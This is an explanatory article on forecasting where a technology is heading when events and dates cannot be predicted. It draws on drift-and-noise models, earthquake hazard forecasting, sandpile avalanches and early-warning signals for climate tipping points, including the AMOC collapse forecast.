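# Predicting the direction of transformative technology when events and dates cannot be predicted

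## What is a forecast of direction, and how can it hold when events and dates are unknown?

A forecast of direction is a claim about where something is heading that leaves out the events and dates along the way. For example, someone can expect computing to keep getting cheaper without knowing which company will make the next good chip or when. Similarly, we can use a simple calculation to predict how much the pressure will rise when we heat the air in a sealed bottle, even though we can't predict where any single molecule will be a second from now.

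James Clerk Maxwell, the Scottish physicist who worked out much of the statistics of gases, pointed out in his 1873 lecture *Molecules* that nobody had ever seen or handled a single molecule. So he worked with large groups of them and relied on what he called "the regularity of averages". *The physical modelling of society* (Ball, 2002) puts that phrase in its historical context.

The regularity comes from the large number of molecules. If they move independently of one another, the random part of their average shrinks with the square root of their number. Chance shifts the average by about 10% with a hundred molecules and 0.1% with a million. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so chance shifts their average by less than one part in a hundred billion.

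Maxwell took some of his confidence in this method from social statistics. Ball traces the influence back through the astronomer Laplace, who in 1781 attributed the near-equal numbers of boys and girls born in Paris to chance, and through the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, whose work Maxwell read shortly before he started on gases. So ideas about societies shaped the study of gases before the comparison was made in the other direction.

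Forecasts of group behaviour are less reliable when the group is small or its members' errors are related. *A Beautiful Math* (Siegfried, 2006) recalls psychohistory, Isaac Asimov's fictional science, whose practitioners forecast the behaviour of billions of people as a chemist forecasts the behaviour of a gas. One of Asimov's characters concedes that the errors would be larger for people, because there are far fewer humans than atoms and each one counts for more. A new technology may depend on only a few dozen firms and governments, so the errors could be larger still. Molecular motions cancel because they are unrelated, but firms that borrow at the same interest rate or copy the same rival share errors that do not cancel, even across a thousand firms.

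### Terms

A *transformative technology* changes economies and societies on the scale of the industrial revolution. Steam power is the standard past example, and advanced AI is the main current candidate. An *event* is a single occurrence with a date, such as an invention, a bankruptcy, an accident or a new law. A technology's *trajectory* is its broad course and its effects over years or decades. A *timeline* is a forecast of when something will happen.

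A *structural force* is a lasting feature of a system, such as an incentive or a cost curve, that pushes many separate events the same way. For example, the money to be made from cheaper lighting motivated many inventors who had never met, and it would have kept motivating the others if any one of them had quit. People who forecast direction are betting that such forces will shape the overall trajectory however individual events turn out.

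### Five kinds of claim

People who talk about where a technology is going may mean any of five things, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

A forecast of direction may name an endpoint, which is a state that the system will reach by some route, at some time. "People will eventually build a heavier-than-air flying machine" was a correct forecast of this kind. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) treats the eventual arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do nearly all intellectual work that people can do) as predictable in the same sense. But a forecast that gives an endpoint with no date can never be proved wrong, because whoever holds it can always say that more time is needed.

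A forecast of direction may be a claim about the order in which technologies arrive. For example, people had to learn to grind lenses before they could build a telescope (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). A claim about order can be right even when neither date can be predicted, and a single technology that arrives out of order is enough to refute it.

A rate is much easier to check because it can be measured again every year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year on average since 1980. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-run trend.

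Other claims describe the distribution of event sizes. An engineer might say that a power grid will have ten blackouts that hit ten thousand homes for every one that hits a hundred thousand, without predicting when any of them will happen. Seismologists make similar claims about earthquakes. Testing such a claim takes a long record, and the largest events, which matter most, appear in it least often.

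The last kind of forecast is conditional. It says that if certain incentives persist, firms or governments will act in a certain way. Barnett and colleagues, for example, argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it gives its adopters quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Most arguments from incentives have this form, even when the condition is unstated. If the incentive disappears, the forecast no longer applies, and nobody learns whether it was sound.

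It is easy to move from one kind of forecast to another without noticing. The fall in solar module prices, for example, is among the most solid rates in the history of technology, but it describes only one component, and Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of a solar installation have not fallen as fast. A reader who concludes from module prices that solar will supply most electricity has moved from a rate to an endpoint, which depends on the whole system, storage, the cost of competing sources, and what governments permit.

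### A model with drift and noise

The pressure in a bottle settles at a level, whereas a technology is going somewhere, so a forecast of direction needs a model with movement in it. The simplest is a random walk with drift, which is also what Farmer and Lafond use for the logarithm of a technology's cost. This year's value equals last year's value, plus a fixed drift, plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

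Here μ is the drift, the average yearly movement beneath the ups and downs, and nₜ is the shock in year t.

Suppose a quantity starts at zero and drifts up by 1 a year, with yearly shocks that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. About two in three shocks are smaller than 3 in size, but many are bigger than the drift, so someone who watched for a year or two would see mostly noise.

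After t years, the drift has added t. The shocks have partly cancelled, and their sum has a standard deviation of 3√t. The chance that the quantity is above its starting value is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below √t ÷ 3. After one year this is 63%, not much better than even. After 25 years, the drift has added 25, the standard deviation of the summed shocks is 15, and the chance is 95%.

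The invented example is fairly noisy by the standards of real technologies, though not absurdly so. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24. For primary aluminium it fell by 0.02 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.08. By the same arithmetic, the chance that the cost is lower after one year is about 98% for transistors and 60% for aluminium, which is closer to the invented example.

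Now ask for a date instead. When does the quantity first reach 10? Engineers meet the same problem when a molecule drifts down a channel of moving fluid towards a receiver, and Salariseddigh and Deppe (2026), in *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels*, set out the standard result. If the drift is v, the noise σ and the distance d, the time of first arrival has a mean of d/v and a variance of (mean)³/λ, where λ = d²/σ². With the numbers above, the mean is 10 years, λ is about 11.1 and the variance is 90, so the standard deviation is about 9.5 years. (The formula tracks the quantity continuously. Checking only once a year makes the wait slightly longer.)

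The standard deviation of the arrival time is nearly as large as its mean, so the date is hard to predict. The distribution is also lopsided, with half of runs reaching 10 within about seven years, one in ten within two and a half, and one in ten still short of it after 21. A forecaster can therefore be 95% sure that the quantity will be higher in 25 years and still miss the date of a modest milestone by a decade without making a mistake.

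Forecasts of dates are also more sensitive to the drift than forecasts of direction. If the drift is 0.5 instead of 1, the chance of a rise over 25 years falls from 95% to 80%, but the forecast direction stays the same. The mean wait to reach 10 rises from 10 years to 20, and its standard deviation nearly triples, to about 27 years.

### When the drift is itself uncertain

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the drift exactly, which nobody does in practice. Suppose the best guess is still 1, but the true drift is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1 around that guess. There is then a 16% chance that the true drift is below zero and the quantity is heading down.

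The variance after t years is now 9t + t². The shocks contribute 9t, as before, and doubt about the drift contributes t², because an error of 1 a year in the drift becomes an error of t after t years. The chance that the quantity is higher than at the start is now the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t ÷ √(9t + t²).

| Years ahead | Chance of a rise, drift known | Chance of a rise, drift uncertain |
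|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 62% |
| 9 | 84% | 76% |
| 25 | 95% | 80% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 83% |
| Limit | 100% | 84% |

Doubt about the drift adds little to the uncertainty over one year but accounts for nearly all of it over a century. As t grows, 9t becomes trivial beside t² and the ratio approaches 1. A forecast made at the start can therefore approach 84% confidence, the probability that the drift is positive, but cannot exceed it, however distant the date.

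Each year's shock is independent of the last, so shocks average out, but a mistake about the structure, such as the drift, repeats every year and accumulates. The gas analogy is limited for the same reason.

Farmer and Lafond derive the same split for real cost forecasts. If a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The first term is accumulated noise and the second is the error in the estimated drift. They mostly set m to 5, which makes the two terms equal five years out. At 20 years the terms are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the drift. Investors have the same problem. Pástor and Stambaugh's *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?* found that, from an investor's point of view, shares are substantially more volatile over long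 horizons than short ones, partly because the underlying parameters remain uncertain even with two centuries of data.

Two things can raise the ceiling, and the first is a longer record. In the example, nine years of observations with no other knowledge would give an estimate of the drift with a standard deviation of 1, and 25 years would reduce that to 0.6. If the best estimate were still 1, the ceiling would then be 95%. This works only if the drift stays constant over the period measured, and new technologies rarely come with 25 years of data. Nuclear and solar power both entered use in the late 1950s. Over the following decades, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose, by a factor of two or three, while the price of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,330. In 1960 there was no price history from which to predict this difference.

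The record of other technologies helps with this. Farmer and Lafond pooled data from many of them and estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. This is a proper forecast of direction because it gives a probability that accounts for the possibility that the trend breaks.

An argument can also raise the ceiling on confidence. If a forecaster has an independent reason to rule out a negative drift, the 16% no longer applies and confidence can climb towards certainty again, even though the size of the drift, and so the timeline, remains vague. Forecasters who appeal to structural forces, such as "competition will always reward firms that automate", are trying to rule out negative drifts by reasoning, before seeing the data. If the reasoning is wrong, they end up very confident in the wrong sign, and waiting will not average out the mistake.

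### What is in dispute

Almost everyone accepts that some quantities have a drift and that dates are hard to predict. They disagree about how much of a technology's future has a drift that people can know beforehand. Barnett and colleagues hold that nearly all of it does, because physics and economic incentives fix the course and bans or campaigns only delay it. Others, including Yudkowsky, claim much less. They think that a few endpoints are predictable, but that most of the future is not and dates almost never are. Many historians of technology hold that the destination itself is open, and that laws, early accidents and choices decide which technologies a society ends up with and what it does with them. In terms of the model, this means that people partly set the drift and can change it after the forecaster has measured it, sometimes because they heard the forecast.

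## What can be forecast about earthquakes and avalanches?

People who claim to know a technology's direction but not its dates often compare the technology to a geological fault. A fault is a simpler case, because forecasts don't change how the Earth's plates move.

In California, the Pacific Plate slides northwest past the North American Plate. Satellite positioning puts the motion across the San Francisco Bay region at 1.6 inches (4 centimetres) a year, according to *Earthquake Odds*, a guide from the United States Geological Survey. Friction locks many of the faults between the plates, so the rock on either side bends and stores strain until a fault slips. Over millennia, the slip has to match the plates' motion. Geologists can check the satellite rate against much older evidence. On the San Gregorio Fault, slip has moved one half of a buried stream channel about 1,000 feet from the other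 in 80,000 years, or roughly 0.15 inches a year.

The 1906 San Francisco earthquake moved the San Andreas Fault by as much as 25 feet. Storing that much slip would take nearly 190 years, even if all of the region's plate motion loaded that one fault. Plate motion determines the total slip over the long run, but not the day of any earthquake or whether the slip comes from a few huge earthquakes, many moderate ones, or slow creep that nobody feels.

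### Hazard forecasts and the Gutenberg-Richter law

Seismologists distinguish earthquake prediction from hazard forecasting. In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997) define a prediction as a statement of a future earthquake's time, place and magnitude, within stated limits, that is reliable and precise enough to justify the cost of acting on it. A hazard forecast gives the probability of an earthquake of a given size in a region over a long period, with no date for any one event. Geller and colleagues think prediction is close to hopeless, but they recommend forecasts over 30 to 100 years to people who design buildings.

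Hazard forecasts rely on a regularity that the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described in the 1940s. If N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a region, then

log₁₀ N = a − bM

The value *a* measures how active the region is, and *b*, which is usually close to 1, measures how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose a region has ten earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more a year and *b* is 1. Then *a* is 6, and earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. If the earthquakes also arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*Nt*), where *N* is the average number per year at or above the chosen magnitude.

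| Magnitude at least | Average number a year | Average gap | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 weeks | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 year | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 10 years | 95% |
| 8 | 0.01 | 100 years | 26% |
| 9 | 0.001 | 1,000 years | 3% |

For magnitude 7, the probability is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%, but the date is still very uncertain. Half of the waits for a magnitude 7 earthquake are shorter than seven years, one in ten is shorter than about a year, and one in ten is longer than 23 years.

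The law is a power law, meaning that events become rarer by a fixed factor each time their size is multiplied by a fixed factor. With each step up in magnitude, there are a tenth as many earthquakes, but each one releases about 32 times as much energy. The earthquakes at each step therefore release about three times as much energy in total as those one step below, so the rare, very large ones release most of the strain.

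Small errors in b matter most for the largest earthquakes. If b is 0.9 instead of 1, the average gap between magnitude 7 earthquakes in the example falls from 10 years to about 6. If b is 1.1, the gap rises to about 16. Either way, a magnitude 7 within 30 years remains likely. But the average gap for magnitude 9 could be anywhere from 400 to 2,500 years. The straight line also cannot extend to ever larger magnitudes, because no fault is infinitely long. Geller and colleagues plot earthquakes worldwide from 1977 to mid-1996, and their fitted curves bend downwards at the largest magnitudes.

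### The San Francisco Bay Area

In 1999, USGS's *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* gave a 70% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region before 2030. A reassessment lowered the figure to 62% for 2003 to 2032. USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) reports that it then rose to 72% for the period up to 2043. In September 2026 it rose to 74%, according to ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

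The formula above treats earthquakes as independent, so a century without one leaves the odds unchanged. The USGS scientists instead assume that a fault that has not slipped for a long time has stored more strain and is more likely to slip. This is why their latest figure for the San Andreas Fault rose from 21.9% to 25.5%, as The Inertia reports. Lucy Jones, a seismologist quoted by ABC News, still would not offer a date: "It could go another hundred years, it could be tomorrow."

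These percentages are less precise than they look. The 62% was a weighted average over rival models, and different choices could have taken it as low as 37% or as high as 87%. At a steady rate, that range runs from one large earthquake every 65 years to one every 15. The region became much quieter after the 1906 earthquake, apparently because the slip relieved strain on most of its faults, and the models differ on what should happen next. Some imply that the quiet should continue for a while, but others have each fault rupture on a fairly regular schedule, which makes the next few decades more dangerous than average.

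One region over one 30-year period is also a poor test of the forecast. Even if the true chance is 74%, there is a 26% chance that no such earthquake strikes, so 30 quiet years would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

### Parkfield

Seismologists had a better chance to test a dated forecast at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas Fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of one every 22 years. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, set out a simple mechanism. The plates load the fault by 2.8 centimetres a year, and each earthquake releases about 60 centimetres of slip, so the fault takes a little over 21 years to reach its breaking point again.

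The 1934 earthquake came roughly a decade too early to fit the pattern. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a nearby shock had set it off prematurely and that the 1966 earthquake had put the sequence back on schedule. They left out 1934, fitted a line through the remaining dates, and predicted the next earthquake for January 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years either side. It should have come before 1993. A national review council endorsed the prediction, and researchers installed instruments around the fault.

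The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. It broke the same section of fault and had the expected magnitude of 6.0, but California's seismic network, CISN, writes in *Comparison with the forecast* that the timing "clearly failed". The rupture also ran in the opposite direction to those in 1922, 1934 and 1966. A magnitude 5 foreshock had come 17 minutes before the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, but the 2004 earthquake had no foreshock. Instruments found no other obvious precursor, and Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible.

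Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, objected before the earthquake came that the prediction dropped 1934 because it did not fit and ignored less contrived explanations. With 1934 included, the five intervals are 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with an average of 21.8 and a standard deviation of 7.2. If the intervals follow a bell curve, a standard 95% range for the next date is 1988 plus or minus about 22 years, or 1966 to 2010. This range includes 2004, but it would have been almost useless for planning. The dates alone could not support the prediction's narrow window, which came from the theory about 1934.

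The NEPEC Working Group, an official panel that reviewed the experiment, made the same diagnosis. It found that estimates of the chance of an earthquake clustered around 10% a year. At that rate, there was nearly a 30% chance of no earthquake between the start of 1993 and September 2004.

The prediction may deserve less credit than it seems to, even for getting the place and size right. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues that the prediction was vague in several respects and that an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. It also objects to later versions of the theory that faults repeat a characteristic earthquake, because extra adjustable parameters make those versions harder to refute.

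### Why prediction fails

Geller and colleagues attribute the difficulty of predicting earthquakes to how they grow. A rupture starts small, and whether it keeps spreading depends on fine details of stress and rock over a large volume, most of it kilometres underground where nobody can measure them. If any small earthquake has some chance of cascading into a large one, a large one need not begin differently from a small one, and there may be nothing distinctive to detect beforehand.

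Researchers have found little support for claimed earthquake precursors, which include strange animal behaviour, changes in groundwater and electrical signals. People made most of these claims after the earthquake. When a group of prediction researchers set validation criteria and asked for candidate precursors, they received 31, and none fully met the criteria. The usual example of a successful prediction is the 1975 Haicheng earthquake in China. The authorities were said to have evacuated people in time, with very few deaths, but an official Chinese publication later put the deaths at 1,328. Many small shocks had also begun more than a day before the earthquake, and residents who felt them may have left on their own. The next year, the Tangshan earthquake struck without a prediction and killed at least 240,000 people.

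Critics replied in *Cannot earthquakes be predicted?* (1997) that the title of Geller and colleagues' paper went too far and that researchers should keep studying how faults prepare to rupture. That seems fair, since a century of failure cannot prove that prediction is impossible, but Geller and colleagues had not relied on such a proof. They argued that each failed attempt makes the next one less likely to succeed, and that it doesn't matter in practice whether prediction is impossible or just extremely hard.

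Anyone who tests a new method also has to count its false alarms. Suppose that a region has a magnitude 7 earthquake once every ten years on average, and that a method gives an alarm in the week before 90% of them but also in 5% of ordinary weeks. Ten years contain about 520 weeks, so the method would give an average of about 26 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones per decade. Someone who evacuated at every alarm would be right about once in 30 times. The same arithmetic applies to machine-learning methods, which search seismic records for patterns that people have missed. For a fair test, they must issue their alarms before the earthquakes happen, because it is easy to find a preceding pattern once the date is known.

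Aftershocks can be partly forecast. After a large earthquake, the rate of further ones jumps and then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so there are about a tenth as many on the tenth day as on the first. Aftershock models assume that every earthquake can trigger others, and that larger ones trigger more. Seismologists use these models to estimate the odds of further shocks in the coming days from the latest list of shocks. The odds of a bigger earthquake can rise many times over, but they usually start very low. The models don't help forecast a first shock that follows a quiet period, as the one at Parkfield did.

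### When the hazard forecast is wrong

A forecast can be badly wrong even if it gives no exact date. Before 2011, Japanese government seismologists gave a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years off Miyagi, on the northeastern Tohoku coast. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck there, releasing about 150 times as much energy as the one they forecast. On the national hazard map, the chance of shaking that strong had been less than 0.1% in 30 years. The tsunami went over 10-metre sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

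Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) explain in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* that the mapmakers had divided the offshore trench into segments and assumed that these would not break together, which limited the largest earthquake they expected to about magnitude 8. In 2011, five segments broke at once. The assumption had seemed reasonable because the available history of that trench included no magnitude 9 earthquake, and because a well-known 1980 analysis had found such earthquakes only where young plates sink quickly, while the plate off Tohoku is old.

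But the 1980 pattern appeared only because the record was short. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950, so most trenches that could produce one had not done so in that time. A magnitude 9.3 earthquake off Sumatra in 2004 had already broken the pattern, on a trench where the theory allowed about magnitude 8 at most. At Tohoku, geologists had found deposits from a huge tsunami in 869, and satellite measurements showed strain building faster than it should have if the plates were mostly creeping past each other. The mapmakers had not yet taken much of this evidence into account.

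The seismologists were right that the plates were moving and that the stress would be released, but they were wrong about how large an earthquake could be, which mattered most for the height of a sea wall. In the city of Kamaishi, 935 people died, many of whom could have evacuated after the warnings but believed the city's $1.6 billion breakwater would protect them.

Stein and Friedrich (2014) describe two surprises besides Tohoku. The 2010 Haiti earthquake struck a fault that a 2001 map had marked as low hazard, and the shaking in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011 was much stronger than the maps had predicted for the next 10,000 years. Geller urged seismologists to discard Japan's map and the methods behind it. In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) disagreed, arguing that the critics had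 confused observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake.

A list of surprises cannot settle this, because even with a sound map, shaking should exceed the mapped value at some sites. *Do PSHA Maps Overpredict or Are There Shaking Deficits in the Historic Record?* explains that if a map shows the shaking each site should exceed once in T years on average, the chance that a site exceeds it during t years of records is 1 − e^(−t/T). That project assembled 162 years of shaking reports for California. Over that period, about 29% of sites should have exceeded their value on a map with T = 475. A much higher or lower share would be evidence against the map, although the sites are far from independent tests because one big earthquake shakes many of them together.

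In *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024) compared hazard models with historical records of shaking in California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France. The models seemed to predict too much shaking, whereas the map for Tohoku had predicted too little. Much of the gap came from the equations that convert old descriptions of shaking into modern measurements. In a related conference abstract, Salditch, Stein and colleagues (2024) found no evidence of a systematic problem with hazard mapping. That is reassuring about the method on average, but it would not have helped anyone who relied on the Tohoku map.

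### Snow avalanches

Avalanche forecasters, unlike seismologists, can dig down and look at the part that is likely to fail. The most dangerous avalanches usually start where a stiff slab of snow lies on a weak layer, often frost crystals that formed on the surface before a storm buried them. New snow, wind-blown snow or the weight of a skier can break the weak layer at one point. The crack then spreads beneath the slab, and if the slope is steeper than about 30 degrees, the slab slides.

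An avalanche forecast can cover a particular day because the load on the snowpack can change within hours. Forecasters in Europe and North America use five danger levels, from low to very high or extreme. They choose a level based on how easily an avalanche could start, how widespread the unstable spots are, and how large the avalanches could be. They give the level for a region and do not predict which slope will slide, because the weak layer can be fragile in one place and sound a few metres away.

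The accuracy of these levels is hard to measure because no instrument records the true danger. A day without avalanches does not show that the level was too high, since perhaps nobody skied the unstable slopes. Researchers therefore compare the forecast with the judgement of trained observers who were in the same area that day, and must account for observers sometimes disagreeing.

### The sandpile model

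The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed a much simpler kind of avalanche in 1987. Their sandpile is a set of rules on a square grid:

1. Each cell holds some number of grains. A cell with three or fewer is stable.
2. Drop one grain on a cell chosen at random.
3. If a cell reaches four grains, it topples, losing four grains and passing one to each of its four neighbours.
4. A grain that passes over the edge of the grid is gone.
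5. Keep toppling until every cell is stable, and only then drop the next grain.

Suppose two neighbouring cells hold three grains each and a new grain lands on one of them. That cell topples and gives its neighbour a fourth grain, so the neighbour topples too and passes one grain back. If many cells nearby also hold three grains, the avalanche can cross the whole grid. The size of an avalanche is the number of topplings.

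Whatever its starting state, the grid fills until, on average, one grain falls off the edge for each one dropped. This balance corresponds to the one between plate motion and slip. It arises without anyone tuning the system, which is why Bak and his colleagues called the behaviour self-organised criticality. On a large grid, slightly more than half of the grains cause no toppling at all. But each grain has to travel from where it lands to the edge, and on a grid of 100 by 100 cells this takes an average of more than 350 topplings per grain. Most of these topplings occur in a small share of very large avalanches. Avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law, up to a limit set by the size of the grid.

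The model predicts the average flow and the distribution of avalanche sizes, but not which grain will start the next large avalanche. Only the landing place of each grain is random, so someone who knew the next landing place and the number of grains in every cell could calculate the next avalanche exactly, while an observer who knows only the pile's average height could not. Geller and colleagues think that earthquake forecasters are in much the same position as this observer, and they cite the power law of earthquake sizes as support.

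This support is weaker than it looks, because many other processes also produce power laws. The sandpile also leaves out aftershocks and variation in strength, both of which matter in real faults. The model shows that a system can have very regular statistics while its individual events remain unpredictable in practice, but it cannot show that any particular system works this way.

### What a dateless forecast needs

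Seismologists can forecast hazards because they can measure the force that drives earthquakes and because small earthquakes are common. If a region has ten magnitude 5 earthquakes a year, a few years of records are enough for a decent estimate of its activity, and seismologists can use the Gutenberg-Richter law to extend that estimate to larger earthquakes that have rarely occurred there.

Forecasting the largest earthquakes also requires a long record. Seismograms in the San Francisco Bay region go back only to about 1900, so geologists dig trenches to look for older ruptures. A trench in El Cerrito revealed between four and seven large earthquakes on the Hayward Fault in 2,200 years, or one every 310 to 550 years or so on average, which still leaves the rate uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

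Engineers can use a rate like this without knowing when an earthquake will come, and hazard models provide the scientific basis for building codes. A common standard requires an ordinary building to withstand shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Setting 1 − e^(−50/T) equal to 10% gives a return period T of about 475 years, so engineers design for the shaking that the site should exceed once in 475 years on average. The building needs the same strength whether the earthquake comes in its third year or its forty-eighth. But if the hazard model sets the maximum magnitude too low, as it did off Tohoku, a building that follows the code exactly can still be too weak.

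## Can an approaching phase transition be detected in advance?

Seismologists have found no reliable sign that a fault is about to rupture. Some other systems should be easier to forecast because they change measurably as they approach a threshold. The standard examples are phase transitions, abrupt changes in a system's overall state when a condition such as temperature crosses a threshold.

### Freezing water

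At normal pressure, water's freezing point is 0°C. But clean water can stay liquid well below that, and tiny pure droplets can reach almost −40°C. To freeze, the water needs a first crystal that is large enough to grow. Molecules keep clustering into tiny crystals by chance, and nearly all of these melt again at once, because making a crystal's surface costs energy while making its interior releases energy. For a crystal of radius R, the total energy change is

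4πR²γ − (4/3)πR³g

where γ is the cost per unit of surface and g is the energy released per unit of volume. This total rises until R reaches 2γ/g and then falls. A crystal smaller than that tends to melt, but a larger one tends to grow until all the water is ice.

We can be confident that supercooled water in a freezer will eventually turn to ice, but we can't predict when. At a constant temperature, the chance that a crystal large enough to keep growing will form is the same every minute, so an hour without ice doesn't make ice any more or less likely in the next hour. Measuring the water beforehand doesn't help either, because it does not gradually become more like ice.

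### Universality

Water also has a transition that needs no first crystal. If we heat liquid water and steam together in a sealed container, the liquid gets less dense and the steam gets denser until they become identical at 374°C. Near this critical temperature T_c, the difference in density shrinks in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, where β is about 0.33.

Carbon dioxide and xenon have the same β, and so does the magnetism of some magnets as they are heated. Physicists call this universality. It arises because fluctuations near the critical temperature extend across regions far larger than a molecule, so the behaviour depends on a few general features, such as the number of dimensions, and hardly at all on the forces between particular molecules.

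Universality is attractive to a forecaster, who could use it to recognise an approaching threshold without an accurate model of the system. But it describes how a system behaves near its threshold, not where the threshold is. The critical temperature is 31°C for carbon dioxide and 17°C for xenon, and somebody has to measure each one.

Climate scientists and ecologists use the related idea of a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different stable state and does not easily return. In the simplest case, called a saddle-node or fold bifurcation, a slow change in conditions makes the present state less and less stable until it disappears. Close to the tipping point, the same short equation describes every system of this kind.

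### Critical slowing down

Many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they near a threshold, a pattern called critical slowing down. Similarly, a ball in a bowl takes longer to settle after a nudge as the bowl gets shallower.

Suppose a system returns towards its resting state at rate *r*. After one unit of time, a fraction e^(−*r*) of any disturbance remains, which is about 37% if *r* is 1 and 90% if *r* is 0.1. This fraction is also the correlation between successive readings taken one unit of time apart, so the correlation rises from about 0.37 to 0.90 as *r* falls from 1 to 0.1.

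The fluctuations also get larger. Random shocks add a fixed amount, σ², to the variance in each unit of time, while the system's recovery removes 2*r* times the current variance. These balance when the variance is σ²/(2*r*), so a tenfold fall in *r* makes the variance ten times larger.

For a fold bifurcation, *r* is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. Suppose conditions move steadily towards a threshold 100 years away and *r* starts at 1 per month.

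| Years to threshold | Recovery rate *r* | Correlation between monthly readings | Variance compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.4 times |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 2 times |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 times |

Most of the warning comes late. Halfway to the threshold, the variance has risen by only about 40%, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a short record. The formulas also assume that conditions change slowly enough for the system to keep up, and that assumption becomes less accurate near the threshold.

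### The record of warning signals

In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer and colleagues proposed that rising correlation and variance could warn of transitions in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. Dakos and colleagues had reported in 2008 that slowing down preceded eight abrupt ancient climate shifts. One was the end of "greenhouse" Earth about 34 million years ago, when a tropical climate gave way to an icy one. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) calls the result for that shift, from Pacific sediment cores, an excellent prediction.

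But researchers already knew that the predicted event had happened. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold and selected the runs that had flipped to another state by chance. These runs often showed the supposed warning signals, because a system has to move unusually far from its resting state before it can flip. So even if warning signals precede most known transitions, they may be a poor guide to whether a transition is coming. A fair test would follow many systems before anyone knows which will flip, but few ecological records are long enough. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large meta-analysis in which threshold responses were rarely detectable.

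Some transitions also give no warning. A large shock can push a system into another state even while it still recovers quickly from small disturbances. Conditions can change too fast for the system to follow. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated a system that crossed a fold bifurcation quickly, and correlation and variance did not rise clearly until long after it had passed the threshold. A rapid change can also tip a system that would not have tipped if the same change had happened more slowly. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) tested the standard signals on this kind of tipping in a simple ocean model, and the signals gave false alarms in runs that never tipped.

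Even a correct warning doesn't show what state the system will move to next. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have produced four alternatives to its present state, some of which keep a large part of the ice, so slowing down could precede a minor loss or a total one. Lohmann points out that telling these outcomes apart requires a detailed model of the system, which the signals were supposed to make unnecessary.

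### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The largest dispute over warning signals concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. The circulation partly sustains itself, because the salt it carries north makes the water denser and helps it sink. Rain and melting ice dilute the salt. If the circulation weakens, it carries less salt north, which weakens it further. A collapse would make northern Europe much colder and bring drought to parts of Africa.

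Continuous measurements of the Atlantic circulation began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used an indirect record: sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870, minus twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming. Both the variance and the correlation had risen above their normal range by about 1970. They assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold bifurcation and that conditions had moved towards it at a constant rate since 1924. They then extended this trend to the point where the present state would disappear.

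In July 2023, the University of Copenhagen (2023) announced that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095 with 95% certainty, most likely in 2057. The researchers later found two coding errors and disclosed them in the data archive *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), and the journal published an *Author Correction* (2025). The corrected paper gives a range of 2037 to 2109, with a best estimate of 2065.

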